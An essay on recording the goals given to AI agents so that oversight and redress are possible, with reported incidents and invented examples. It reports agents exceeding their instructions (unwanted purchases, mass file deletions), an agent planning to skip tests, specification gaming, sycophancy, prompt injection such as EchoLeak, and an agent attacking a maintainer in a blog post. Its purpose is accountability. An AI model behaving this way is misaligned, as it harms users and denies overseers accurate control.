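# Recording the Goal an AI Agent Was Given: Evidence for Oversight and Redress

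## Why a log of actions does not show what an agent was told to do

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on the world without a person directing each step. Most current agents run on a large language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file system or a payment account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives research reports, online purchases and software development as examples of agents' tasks. The software around the model usually logs what the agent does, but the evidence of what people told it to achieve is separate, and may be held in another company's system or disappear after a few weeks. A goal record is a stored account of the instruction's content, who gave it, when it applied and how it changed.

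In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the user challenges the charge, the retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task, so none shows whether the agent, acting for that user, stayed within the task's limits.

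Many websites use OAuth, a security standard under which a user approves an application and the application then presents an access token, data that the site accepts as evidence of authority. Access that the user approved weeks ago can still permit checkout today, even if the agent's current instruction is only to search. The retailer cannot see that instruction because it never leaves the agent's provider.

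Luitel sets out five things that would have to be in place before such records could settle the dispute:

- The provider binds the user's account, the particular agent and the task together in one authorisation record, at a specific time.
- The provider turns the request into limits specific to the task (search for 15 minutes, no purchase, no passing of purchasing power to another agent), and the user approves them before the agent starts.
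- A reference unique to the job travels with each request, so that the companies can match their entries.
- Someone checks each action against the limits before it happens. At checkout this is the retailer, which refuses the sale even if the agent's token would allow it.
- Each company keeps its records in a form that exposes later alteration.

The provider also keeps the user's original words, because the limits may misstate them. Luitel reports no trial of this design. Payment companies have begun to build parts of it with signed mandates, and a bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would require some agents to keep records of their actions.

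Designs of this kind rely heavily on two cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length string computed from any piece of data by a public formula. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one, so anyone who kept the hash of "do not buy" can later check whether a text is the original. With a good formula, there is no practical way to find a second text with the same hash.

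A signer creates a digital signature from data using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that data. The retailer could therefore verify who issued the shirt authorisation and whether anyone had changed it. But the signature would still be valid if the provider had misunderstood the request and signed the wrong limits.

### What the person wanted, what they said and what the agent did

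An audit trail is a time-ordered record kept so that others can later reconstruct and judge what happened. Definitions differ on where the record has to begin. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, says a trail should be good enough to reconstruct a transaction "from inception to final results". One definition of *audit log* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is only "a chronological record of system activities". An agent's transaction begins with an instruction, which a complete list of system activities can leave out.

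A specification is any explicit statement of what an agent should achieve, whether in words, code, tests or a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour during training). A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, such as the shirt buyer or an airline that puts an agent on its customer service desk. The airline is also the deployer, the organisation that configures the agent and puts it to use.

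What the principal wanted, the goal the agent was given, the goal it pursued, and the outcome can all differ. Nobody else can observe what the principal wanted, and the principal may not have thought it through. The goal given is the objective and limits that people or other systems communicated to the agent. The goal pursued is the objective that best explains what the agent did. In the shirt case, the buyer may have wanted to compare prices. The goal given was to find a shirt under $30 without buying it, while the goal pursued, judging by the order, was to obtain one. The outcome was a charge, which is what the retailer's log records.

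The goal an agent is given usually includes more than the user's message. Developers or deployers give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before any user writes to it, and users often never see them. Ezell and colleagues recount a case from May 2025, when a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Someone who had only the users' messages could not have explained those answers.

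The goal an agent pursued must always be inferred. This inference involves no claim about an inner life, and Ezell and colleagues are careful to avoid such a claim when they classify agents' errors by their visible flaws. Many agents write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which can reveal what they are trying to do. During one evaluation, for example, an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Although it is useful evidence of the goal the agent pursued, it is poor evidence of the goal it was given, because an agent that has misread its instructions will reason from the misreading.

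An incident in the autumn of 2026 shows how much an outside reader depends on knowing what an agent was asked to do. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who later recovered them through Dropbox. Readers can tell the deletion was an error because they know the task was to renumber pages. Claude afterwards apologised for its "carelessness", but an apology written by the same system after the event is no substitute for a record of the request.

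In the other, larger incident, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was reported to have deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). A successful clean-up could produce the same numbers. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the agent had explicit instructions to modify only a test copy, but misread the boundaries between folders because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder appear inside another. If this brief, secondhand account is right, the deletion was unauthorised because it went beyond those instructions.

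### One deletion, four explanations

An invented case makes the point more exactly. A company's agent deletes 2,000 files from a shared folder. The log holds 2,000 entries, each with a time, the agent's identifier, the delete command, the name of the file and the result "completed". The agent had valid permission to delete files there. The entries could be identical under any of these instructions from a manager:

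| Instruction | What the deletion was | Who has to answer first |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete everything in this folder." | Obedience | The manager |
| "Clear out the old drafts." The agent took every file untouched for a year to be an old draft. | A misreading | The developer or deployer of the agent, and perhaps the manager for the loose wording |
| "Summarise the files in this folder." One file contained hidden text ordering the deletion. | A hijack | The attacker, and the deployer that let a summarising agent delete files |
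| "Get the number of files that fail the format check down to zero." The agent deleted the files that failed. | Specification gaming | Whoever set the target, and the developer whose model took the shortcut |

The right-hand column shows where questions would start, and a court might well divide the blame differently. Even so, the manager bears most of the blame in the first row and hardly any in the third.

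The hijack is an example of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a file or web page as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence planted in the file instead of the request. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything.

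Specification gaming means doing what a specification literally says while defeating its purpose, and only the exact wording distinguishes it from a misreading. Suppose an agent deletes current files from a shared folder. If it was told to delete "old drafts", it misread the instruction, but if it was told to make sure every file in the folder passed a format check, it met its target by deleting the ones that failed. If the company recorded only a paraphrase, such as "tidy the shared folder", an investigator could not tell which had happened and might retrain the agent when the target was at fault.

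Philosophers and lawyers have written for two decades about a "responsibility gap" between the harm a learning system does and anyone who can answer for it. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harm done by groups of agents, follows earlier work in dividing the responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The file deletion suggests that part of the responsibility gap is missing evidence, because every row of the table has somebody in its last column, but the company has no way to find out which row it is in.

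### What current logs leave out

A tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient. Published descriptions of agent systems also cover agents' actions more fully than their authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Monitoring or traces of the agent's actions were clear in 37 documents, the boundaries of its authority in 17, and a way to contest an action in only one, which concerned contestable AI in general. The study selected documents rich in detail, a single coder classified them, and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts describe disclosure and cannot show how common such controls are.

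A log can also follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* in full without containing any of the goal the agent was given. The conventions are part of an open technical standard for the data that software emits about how it runs. For each call to an agent, they require the name of the operation and the name of the model's provider, but the system instructions and the messages sent to the model are "Opt-In". The conventions warn that these fields may hold sensitive information, including personal data about users, which is a decent reason not to require them.

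Some products store the evidence in separate places. Microsoft states that its audit logs for agents made with Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, contain a conversation's identifier but not its text, which a different product "attempts to retrieve". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) discusses who is accountable when one agent has another delete a file, and tells builders to log the task description. Yet its sample record has fields for a task number, the skill used, the permissions and the outcome, but none for the description, an omission that looks more like an oversight than Microsoft's does.

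Adding the prompt to the log would solve only part of this problem. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that a dashboard can record prompts and tool names but still lack the approvals, the caller's identity and any guarantee that the entries are intact. In the file case, such a dashboard might show the words "delete everything" but not whether the manager wrote them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, advising developers to log an agent's inputs and how it broke its goal into parts, and deployers to protect those logs against tampering.

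The instruction may also be deleted before anyone looks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or longer if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. A buyer who notices a strange charge six weeks later may find that the charge is still on record but the instruction behind it has been deleted.

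### Who needs the missing evidence

An overseer, whether a person or a program, watches an agent while it works and can stop it. The overseer needs the goal in a form that can be compared with the agent's next action before that action takes effect. A log read later offers no protection against an event like the September deletion, which reportedly removed more than 400 files a second. Asking a person to approve every step also works poorly because, as Shi and DiFranzo note, constant requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. An overseer who knows the task can interrupt only for actions that fall outside it or that nobody can undo.

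An investigator wants to know what caused a harm, partly to prevent a repeat. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already argued that activity logs could tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. Ezell and colleagues ask for system prompts, user prompts and outside material as well as actions, because the remedy depends on which of them went wrong. For the 2,000 files, the remedy might be clearer wording, a filter for planted text, narrower permissions or a better target. Public accounts of EchoLeak described what happened but left out the details needed to pinpoint why Copilot complied. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs to establish that.

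Someone seeking redress, meaning a refund, compensation or a corrected decision, has to persuade another party. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a verifiable record of agents' actions, treats knowing what happened and proving it to third parties as separate needs. The person harmed may never have dealt with the agent, for example a colleague whose files were in the shared folder or a passenger whose booking another traveller's agent cancelled. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that such a person may need only a narrow extract showing the action that affected them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to have it corrected. Often they cannot ask even for that, because nobody has told them that an agent was involved. The shirt buyer is better placed but still depends on the agent's provider for proof of the instruction, and that provider may be the company that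 owes the refund.

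## What a record of the goal has to contain

An agent acts on more than its user's message. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to keep printer paper in stock for at most $400 a month. The company that trained the model has already shaped its behaviour, and the firm that runs the agent has added its own instructions. The agent will then set itself smaller tasks, such as checking a supplier's prices. A goal record has to cover all of these, although different organisations hold the evidence.

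### Five levels of instruction

The deepest level is the training objective. A developer scores a model's answers with a reward function or some other grader, often one built from people's ratings, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ezell and colleagues point out that a reward function is part of the system but also encodes a goal. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering, which no user or deployer had requested. Only the developer holds the training data, the grader and the history of changes, but even with these OpenAI could only hypothesise that the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked useful separately.

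Developers also write rules of conduct that apply across their customers, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. For the paper agent, these rules might forbid lying to a supplier to get a discount, which the manager would probably never think to mention. Anyone can read the published text, but establishing which version shaped a particular model requires the developer's own files.

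The system prompt comes before the user's message, and its wording changes over time. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt about news from after the model's training data ended. The model was to just give its cutoff date and never call such news unverified or a rumour. The same question could therefore get different answers in August and October. Whoever wrote the prompt holds its history. For the office agent, that is the firm that deployed it. Software that connects directly to a model may send no system prompt, and the record should then state that there was none.

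Most people would call the user's request the goal, and it is often vague. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for a "concise summary", which is open to interpretation, with a request for three sentences. "Keep printer paper in stock" is closer to the request for a concise summary. The agent's provider normally has the text, and the manager may have a copy in a chat window, but neither copy is sure to last. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites a no-logging arrangement at Google in which logs lasted only 72 hours.

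Finally, the agent breaks the request into subtasks and may pass some to other agents. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Each company may have an accurate copy of the message its own agent received, but to find where the request for a cheap flight was lost, an investigator needs a record of the instruction at every handover. The Singapore Consensus guidance makes the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records consistent, but no one operates all three agents in the flight example.

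### The questions each field answers

Suppose the paper agent spends $380 on 1 March, when the cupboard is already full. If the manager wrote "keep printer paper in stock", the agent bought too much. If the manager wrote "spend $400 a month on printer paper", the agent came close to following the instruction. A summary such as "paper purchasing, $400 monthly" fits both, so the record needs the manager's exact words.

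The record also has to show who wrote the goal and what that person had the authority to approve. A temporary worker may have access to the agent but no power to commit the firm's money. An account name helps to show who typed the request, but that person's authority needs a separate entry. Without that entry, nobody can tell whether the firm had agreed to a purchase under $400.

Suppose an agent told to spend no more than $400 a month spends $380 on 30 March and another $380 on 2 April. It has kept to the limit if "a month" means a calendar month but broken it if "a month" means any 30 days, so the record has to define the term. The record must also show when the instruction took effect and when it ended, because the agent is authorized to place an order an hour before the manager cancels the task but not an hour after.

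If prices rise by summer, $400 might no longer keep the cupboard full. The two halves of the manager's sentence would then conflict, and an agent that had not been told which matters more would have to pick one. Instructions from different levels can also conflict. Ezell and colleagues describe research on instruction hierarchies, in which a model gives some inputs, such as system prompts, precedence over others, such as user messages and tool outputs. In their example, a car dealership's agent with the system prompt "you are a car salesman bot" may still research an unrelated question for a user. Whether that is a fault depends on which instruction takes precedence, and the prompt does not specify this.

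Limits and the test of success need separate entries because an agent can satisfy one and fail the other. An agent that bought nothing would stay under the $400 limit but could let the paper run out. The entry for limits has to specify whether the $400 includes delivery and tax. The test has to define "in stock", since a manager who finds one ream left may think the agent has failed, even though the stock sheet still shows a number above zero.

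Before it acts, the agent should write out the task as it understands it. This restatement helps show when a misunderstanding arose. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. If the restatement reads "order $400 of paper every month", the agent misunderstood the task before it spent anything, and somebody could have corrected it. If the restatement is right, the investigator can look harder at the later steps. The record has to label the restatement as the agent's own, so that nobody mistakes it for the instruction.

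The agent's context, meaning all the input the model had when it responded, can explain an order that the request cannot. A stock sheet that was a week out of date might lead an agent to buy paper nobody needed, even if it misread nothing. A sentence planted in a supplier's web page might have the same result. Ezell and colleagues also ask developers to keep any instructions for using a tool that reached the agent, and to record how they arrived.

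The record should include the model version so that investigators can tell a change in the instructions from a change in the model, as with GPT-4o. To rerun the task, they also need settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The version also identifies the training objective and the rules of conduct, which are too large to copy into every record. The rules may be public, but the developer would probably not release the training data or the grader.

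### The printer-paper record

With these fields filled in, the record for the invented office agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | PAPER-001, version 1 |
| Exact words | Request: "Keep printer paper in stock for at most $400 a month." System prompt, version 12: "Buy only from approved suppliers. If instructions conflict, ask the person who gave them." |
| Author and authority | Request: Maria Okafor, office manager, through her company account; may spend up to $500 a month on office supplies under the firm's purchasing policy. System prompt: IT department, which configures the agent. |
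| Time and period of force | Request received 1 March 2026, 09:12. In force from 09:15 until the manager, or someone with authority over her budget, changes or withdraws it. |
| Priority | Developer's rules of conduct, then the system prompt, then the request. Within the request, the spending limit comes before keeping stock. |
| Limits | $400 per calendar month, including delivery and tax. Printer paper only. Approved suppliers only. |
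| Test of success | At least 10 reams on the stock sheet at 17:00 every working day, and invoices of no more than $400 for the month. |
| Agent's restatement | "Check the stock sheet each working day. Order letter-size paper when fewer than 20 reams remain. Keep at least 10 reams in stock. Spend no more than $400 in a calendar month, including delivery and tax. If that is too little, ask before ordering." Sent 09:13; the manager confirmed it at 09:15. |
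| Material in context | Stock sheet of 1 March, showing 34 reams; approved supplier list of 16 February; one supplier's price page, fetched at 09:12. No notes from earlier tasks. Copies of all three attached. |
| Model version | Model 4.1, temperature 0.2; agent software 2.3; tools: stock sheet, web browser, purchasing account. |

The manager typed one sentence and approved five short ones. Software could supply the times, versions and copies, and the IT department had written the supplier rule long before. Most of the precision came from the agent's restatement, which changed "in stock" to a number of reams and "a month" to a calendar month. If the manager confirmed the restatement without reading it, those details are weaker evidence of what she wanted, but they still show what the agent proposed and when. When the goal changes, version 1 is kept unchanged and a new version is added.

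A record this full contains names, spending powers and business documents, so not everyone should see all of it. Ezell and colleagues distinguish incident reports, which may contain only redacted logs, from the complete logs that developers and deployers keep for investigators. The same division would suit a goal record.

### What current proposals would log

Two of the proposals that come closest to such a record are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft lapses after six months unless a newer version replaces it. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) specifies a log format field by field. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe how users, agents and outside services could each keep records and link them through a shared identifier. Both drafts are individual proposals, not adopted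 standards. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is a proposal by Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft for a meeting to form a working group. The history of Kühlewind's 2026 request for that meeting shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July 2026, but a new version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture draft appeared in September.

The table compares the two drafts with the Singapore Consensus guidance on auditability and with the information Ezell and colleagues want kept for investigators.

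| Field | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz | Singapore Consensus | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | Hash only, mostly optional | Prompts and instructions, format undecided | Inputs | System and user prompts in full |
| Author and authority | The agent's identity and trust level | User, agent, chain of delegation, permissions | Identity comes under a separate principle | Anonymised user identifier; source of the agent's access |
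| Time and period of force | Time of each event; start and end of session | Time of each event; expiry and changes of permission | No specific entry | Time of each event |
| Priority | Optional reference to a policy | None | None | None, though conflicts count as a cause |
| Limits | Tools enabled; optional constraints on a second agent | Scope of permissions | No specific entry | What each tool allows |
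| Test of success | Outcome of each action | None | Outcomes, without a test | None for the task |
| Agent's restatement | Optional hash of its reasoning | Reasoning, where the model exposes it | Goal decomposition and rejected plans | Reasoning |
| Material in context | Hashes | Tool traces, preferably with outputs as hashes | Influence of retrieved information | Outside information in full |
| Model version | Agent version; model optional | Optional proof of what was running | No specific entry | Model, system and settings |

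None of the four has an entry for the order of priority or for a test that the whole task must pass. Sharif defines a successful action as one that "completed as intended", but the format has no field for the intention. A purchase of the wrong paper would count as a success if the payment went through.

Sharif keeps raw inputs out of the log to protect privacy and lets developers store them in a separate system, linked by a record number. Anyone reading the log then needs that other system to see the instruction, since nobody can read it from its hash. A hash can be weak protection for a short text, because anyone can hash likely wordings of an instruction such as "keep printer paper in stock" until one matches.

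The worked example in an earlier version, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* of March 2026, uses six linked entries to record a payment agent making a £500 transfer in 1.21 seconds. The entries include a sanctions check with the result "clear", a decision to approve with a confidence of 0.97, and a closing entry with the trigger "task_complete". No entry states the task or who asked for the payment, and the payee's details appear, if at all, only inside a hash. An auditor could verify that nobody had altered the trail, but couldn't tell from it whether anyone wanted the payment made.

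Kühlewind and Birkholz come closer, because they treat intent as something to record. Their *interaction records* hold prompts, approvals and refusals, and every later action points back to one. They have not yet settled the format of these records, and their draft gives a sample of each of the other three record types but not of this one. In the sample delegation, one agent gives another permission to send email until 10:30 without stating what the email is for. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), another individual draft, links the audit of a session to a separate declaration of intent.

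The Singapore guidance is the most useful on the agent's restatement because it covers how the agent divided up its goal and which plans it rejected. It also recommends that developers build screens where users can inspect what an agent did for them. Ezell and colleagues cover the words and the context best, but their table marks user prompts as evidence about the agent's circumstances and not about its errors of understanding. This seems too narrow, because nobody can show that an agent misunderstood a request without having the request. They also ask developers to describe what the agent was likely trying to achieve each time it used a tool. That description would help, but it is an inference about the goal the agent pursued and should be recorded separately from the goal it was given.

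Code can also omit information that the design calls for. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes an audit trail to record why an agent acted, including the request that triggered each action. But the sample code stores only the time, the session, the action's name, whether the entry was made before the action, and error details if the action fails.

### Reward Reports

An older proposal started from the objective instead of the log. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, suggested that before deploying a learning system, its designers should document what it would optimise. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a document that designers keep updating after release. They observe that two identical traffic models will recommend different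 routes if one minimises travel time and the other fuel, so describing the model alone cannot explain its recommendations.

A record of a reinforcement learning system's objective has to include the discount factor as well as the rewards. The system receives a numerical reward at each step and learns to maximise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A system might have to choose between a reward of 5 now and a reward of 10 three steps later. With γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25, so the system will take the 5. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 9.7, so the system will wait for the 10. From the rewards alone, a reader could not tell which choice the designers had asked for.

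Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to write a Reward Report, which records why they chose a learning method, what they expect of it and what evidence would prove them wrong. Developers already issue *model cards*, short descriptions of a model's properties, but Gilbert and colleagues argue that a series of model cards would not be enough. Model cards leave out the reasons for design choices, and a model can change behind an interface that looks the same to users. A Reward Report also has a change log for the designers' alterations and for harmful or unexpected behaviour that users notice.

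The proposal produced a template, a volunteer project and worked examples, including reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero and a film recommender. In *Deep RL Course*, Lambert teaches the method to students and invites them to add reports to a public collection on GitHub, arguing that companies face little regulation and "the burden of documentation falls on the public". But volunteers can describe a private company's objective only as far as the company discloses it. The developers acknowledged on the project's website, Reward Reports, that many questions remained about where the framework would apply. A Reward Report also describes a system as a whole, so it could help explain why an office agent tends to overspend but would not contain the manager's $400 limit.

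### What the manager left unsaid

The manager never told the agent that the paper must suit the office printer or that deliveries must not block the fire exit. Nobody could list every such expectation, and many come to mind only after something goes wrong. A critic could argue that no record of a goal can be complete because most of the goal is unstated, and that a record that looks complete may mislead the people who rely on it.

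This is true of what the manager wanted, but a goal record is an account of what people and other systems communicated, and software can store all of that. Many disputes can be settled from that record alone. A reviewer can check a $460 spend in March against the limit, a toner purchase against the manager's words, and an order from an unknown supplier against the system prompt. The two orders either side of 1 April are within the limit because the manager confirmed that it applies to each calendar month.

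Suppose instead that the agent buys cheap paper that jams the printer. The record has no entry for quality, but it shows that the manager named no grade and that the agent never asked about one. The saved price page may also include a warning that the paper is unsuitable for laser printers. The parties can then argue about what a competent agent should have assumed without first arguing about who said what. The developer's rules and the system prompt also help, since they are largely answers, set in advance, to questions that users forget to raise.

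The objection is hardest to answer when nobody at any level wrote down a wish because it seemed too obvious. An agent that had eight cases of paper delivered to the fire exit could satisfy every entry in the 1 March record, and the agent's supplier might say so in its defence. Longer restatements would catch some of these unstated wishes, but a manager who has to confirm forty assumptions about printer paper will soon stop reading them. A match with the record is therefore good evidence that the agent kept to its instructions, but much weaker evidence that it acted acceptably. Only a collection of actual complaints could show how often disputes depend on what people stated.

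## Who set the goal and how later changes are recorded

The printer-paper record names Maria Okafor, the office manager, as the requester. Anyone can type a name, so the entry is only as reliable as the evidence of the instruction's provenance, meaning where it came from, through which channel and on whose authority.

The channel matters most for an agent that reads a lot of outside material. Okafor's request came through a chat window that opens only after she logs in to her company account. A sentence on a supplier's web page ("the office manager has approved 50 extra reams") comes through the agent's browser, which doesn't verify who wrote it. Both reach the model as text. The software around the model can tell them apart when they arrive, and it has to save the channel with the text because nobody can work it out later from the words alone.

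A login identifies an account, but a colleague might be using Okafor's. The record should therefore include how the software checked who she was, for example by a password at 08:55 and a code sent to her phone. Proof of her identity would still not commit the firm to a $2,000 order, because she is allowed to spend only $500 a month.

Agents can also give instructions to other agents. When the office agent asks another agent to buy paper, that subtask needs a reference to the original request, here PAPER-001, version 1. Without it, the second agent's log contains an order for paper but no way to find out who wanted it. A subtask also should not carry more authority than its parent, so an agent with $400 to spend cannot give another agent $1,000.

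### One delegation, step by step

Several groups have proposed ways to prove these links cryptographically. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared log to which every agent adds a signed entry. This Internet-Draft is a proposal, like those of Sharif and of Kühlewind and Birkholz, and its first version was set to expire on 19 September 2026.

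Suppose the office agent hands an order to a second agent, run by a purchasing company. Under the draft, this happens:

1. Okafor logs in. An authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens, opens a session and issues a token for the office agent. The token contains a session number, her account as the initiator and an expiry time. It can also point to an approval record and cap the number of agents in the chain (at five, in the draft's example).
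2. The office agent receives her request and writes a subtask: "Order 20 reams of letter-size paper from an approved supplier for no more than $150. Cost centre 114." It hashes the text it received and the text it produced, puts both hashes in an entry with its own identifier and the time, and signs a hash of the entry. The entry goes into a registry that accepts additions but no changes.
3. A filter removes the cost centre, which outsiders don't need. It then signs hashes of the text it received and the text it passed on.
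4. The purchasing agent exchanges the token for a new one, which keeps the session number and lists both agents in order. It reads the filtered subtask, writes an order to a supplier and signs its own pair of hashes.

The registry now holds three entries, where H stands for "the hash of":

| Signed by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent | H(Okafor's request) | H(subtask) |
| Filter | H(subtask) | H(filtered subtask) |
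| Purchasing agent | H(filtered subtask) | H(order) |

Each output hash matches the next input hash; a mismatch would mean that somebody had changed the text between those two steps without recording it. The new token also contains a hash of all the entries so far, which would no longer match if anyone altered one of them. The registry does not keep the tokens, so somebody else has to archive them.

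The design is most useful when companies blame each other. Krishnan and colleagues imagine an agent that passes on a harmful instruction, which a second agent carries out. The first agent's operator then claims that a downstream filter inserted it. An investigator can check the chain for the first agent's signature on the hash of its output. If the filter did insert the instruction, its own entry shows different hashes for its input and output. Most of this checking happens after the event. For low-risk requests, the company that receives a token checks only the token's signature and that it refers to a chain. The draft reserves full verification for disputes and for actions such as deletions and transfers.

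### What the signatures leave unproved

Okafor does not sign anything herself. The authorisation server attests that her account opened the session, and the office agent attests to the words it received, so a faulty or compromised office agent could sign the hash of a request she never made. The IETF's *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, another individual draft, would close this gap by putting a hash of the originator's signed intent into the token. *Intent Provenance Protocol* (Haberkamp, 2026) requires every chain to begin with a human principal. Krishnan and colleagues also allow a system or a schedule to start a session. For an agent that orders paper every Monday, Haberkamp's rule would presumably mean tracing each order to the person who set the schedule.

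These signatures, like any others, would also stay valid if the office agent had misread the request. In the case of the traveller who asked for a cheap flight and got business class, the intent chain could help an investigator find the agent that dropped the word "cheap", but only if somebody had kept the texts, because the registry holds only hashes to protect privacy. The chain records which text went in and out of each system but has no field for a purpose.

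The matching rule requires the purchasing agent's input hash to equal the filter's output hash, so the input hash cannot also cover that agent's system prompt or a web page it opened along the way. If the page contained a planted instruction, the chain would prove that the purchasing agent wrote a bad order but would not show why. The rule also compares each entry with the next one, so it cannot represent branches, such as when an agent sends price checks to three others and creates three subtasks with the same parent. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how authority is passed on and puts a verifiable chain of delegations in the access token itself.

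A hash also can't be used to tell which model produced the text. A companion draft on the computation behind each output, posted by the IETF (2026), gives the example of an agent that claims to use a capable, safety-trained model but runs a cheaper one without that training. The output would have a valid hash whichever model produced it.

### Five kinds of change

Even an accurate record of who set the goal on 1 March can mislead an investigator in June, because the instructions may have changed since. An amendment is any change to the goal after it was first set, including the loss of an instruction. Only some amendments bind the agent, so the record has to show whether each one did.

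| Amendment | Source of the change | Does it replace the goal in force? | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised revision | Someone with authority over the goal | Yes, once it takes effect and reaches the agent | Old and new text, approver, times |
| Unauthorised edit | Someone with access but no approval | No | The same, plus the account used and the time of reversal |
| The agent's own edit | The agent | Only if a principal allowed that edit | Text before and after, and the permission to edit |
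| Injected instruction | Whoever wrote the material the agent read | No | The planted text and its location |
| Loss | Software that shortens the agent's context | No | The context before and after |

Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude chat service are a good example of recorded, authorised revisions. The developer Simon Willison turned them into a version history that lets readers compare revisions line by line. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* that he added the dates himself from Anthropic's page, so that page remains the evidence of when each change happened. The history gives a date for each change but does not identify who approved it.

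#### Grok's system prompt

The approver's name would have mattered at xAI, which had trouble with Grok's system prompt three times in 2025. In February, users noticed a new line in the prompt that told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a post, later deleted, in which Babuschkin wrote that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee evidently had access to make the change and lacked only approval, so a log that did not record approvals would have shown an ordinary revision.

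The change behind Grok's remarks about "white genocide" was made on 14 May. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called it an unauthorised modification that broke internal policy, and said it happened at about 3:15 AM PST. California is on daylight time in May, so 3:15 PST is 4:15 local time, though xAI probably meant 3:15 local time. That one-hour ambiguity could make it unclear which instructions were in force when Grok wrote a particular post, which is a good reason to record times in UTC. In the statement, xAI did not identify who made the change. It promised to publish the prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the public could review each revision.

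In July Grok began posting antisemitic material. According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Whoever released the update may well have had permission to release code. But by xAI's account nobody had decided to restore those instructions, so this too was an unauthorised, though accidental, change to the goal.

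Willison then found that one of the lines xAI blamed, which told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", did not appear anywhere in the published history of the prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand. The software that delivers a prompt to the model should also record it, because a person who updates the record separately can forget or can choose what to include.

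#### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected the change. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents, which keeps an agent's standing instructions in a file named SOUL.md.

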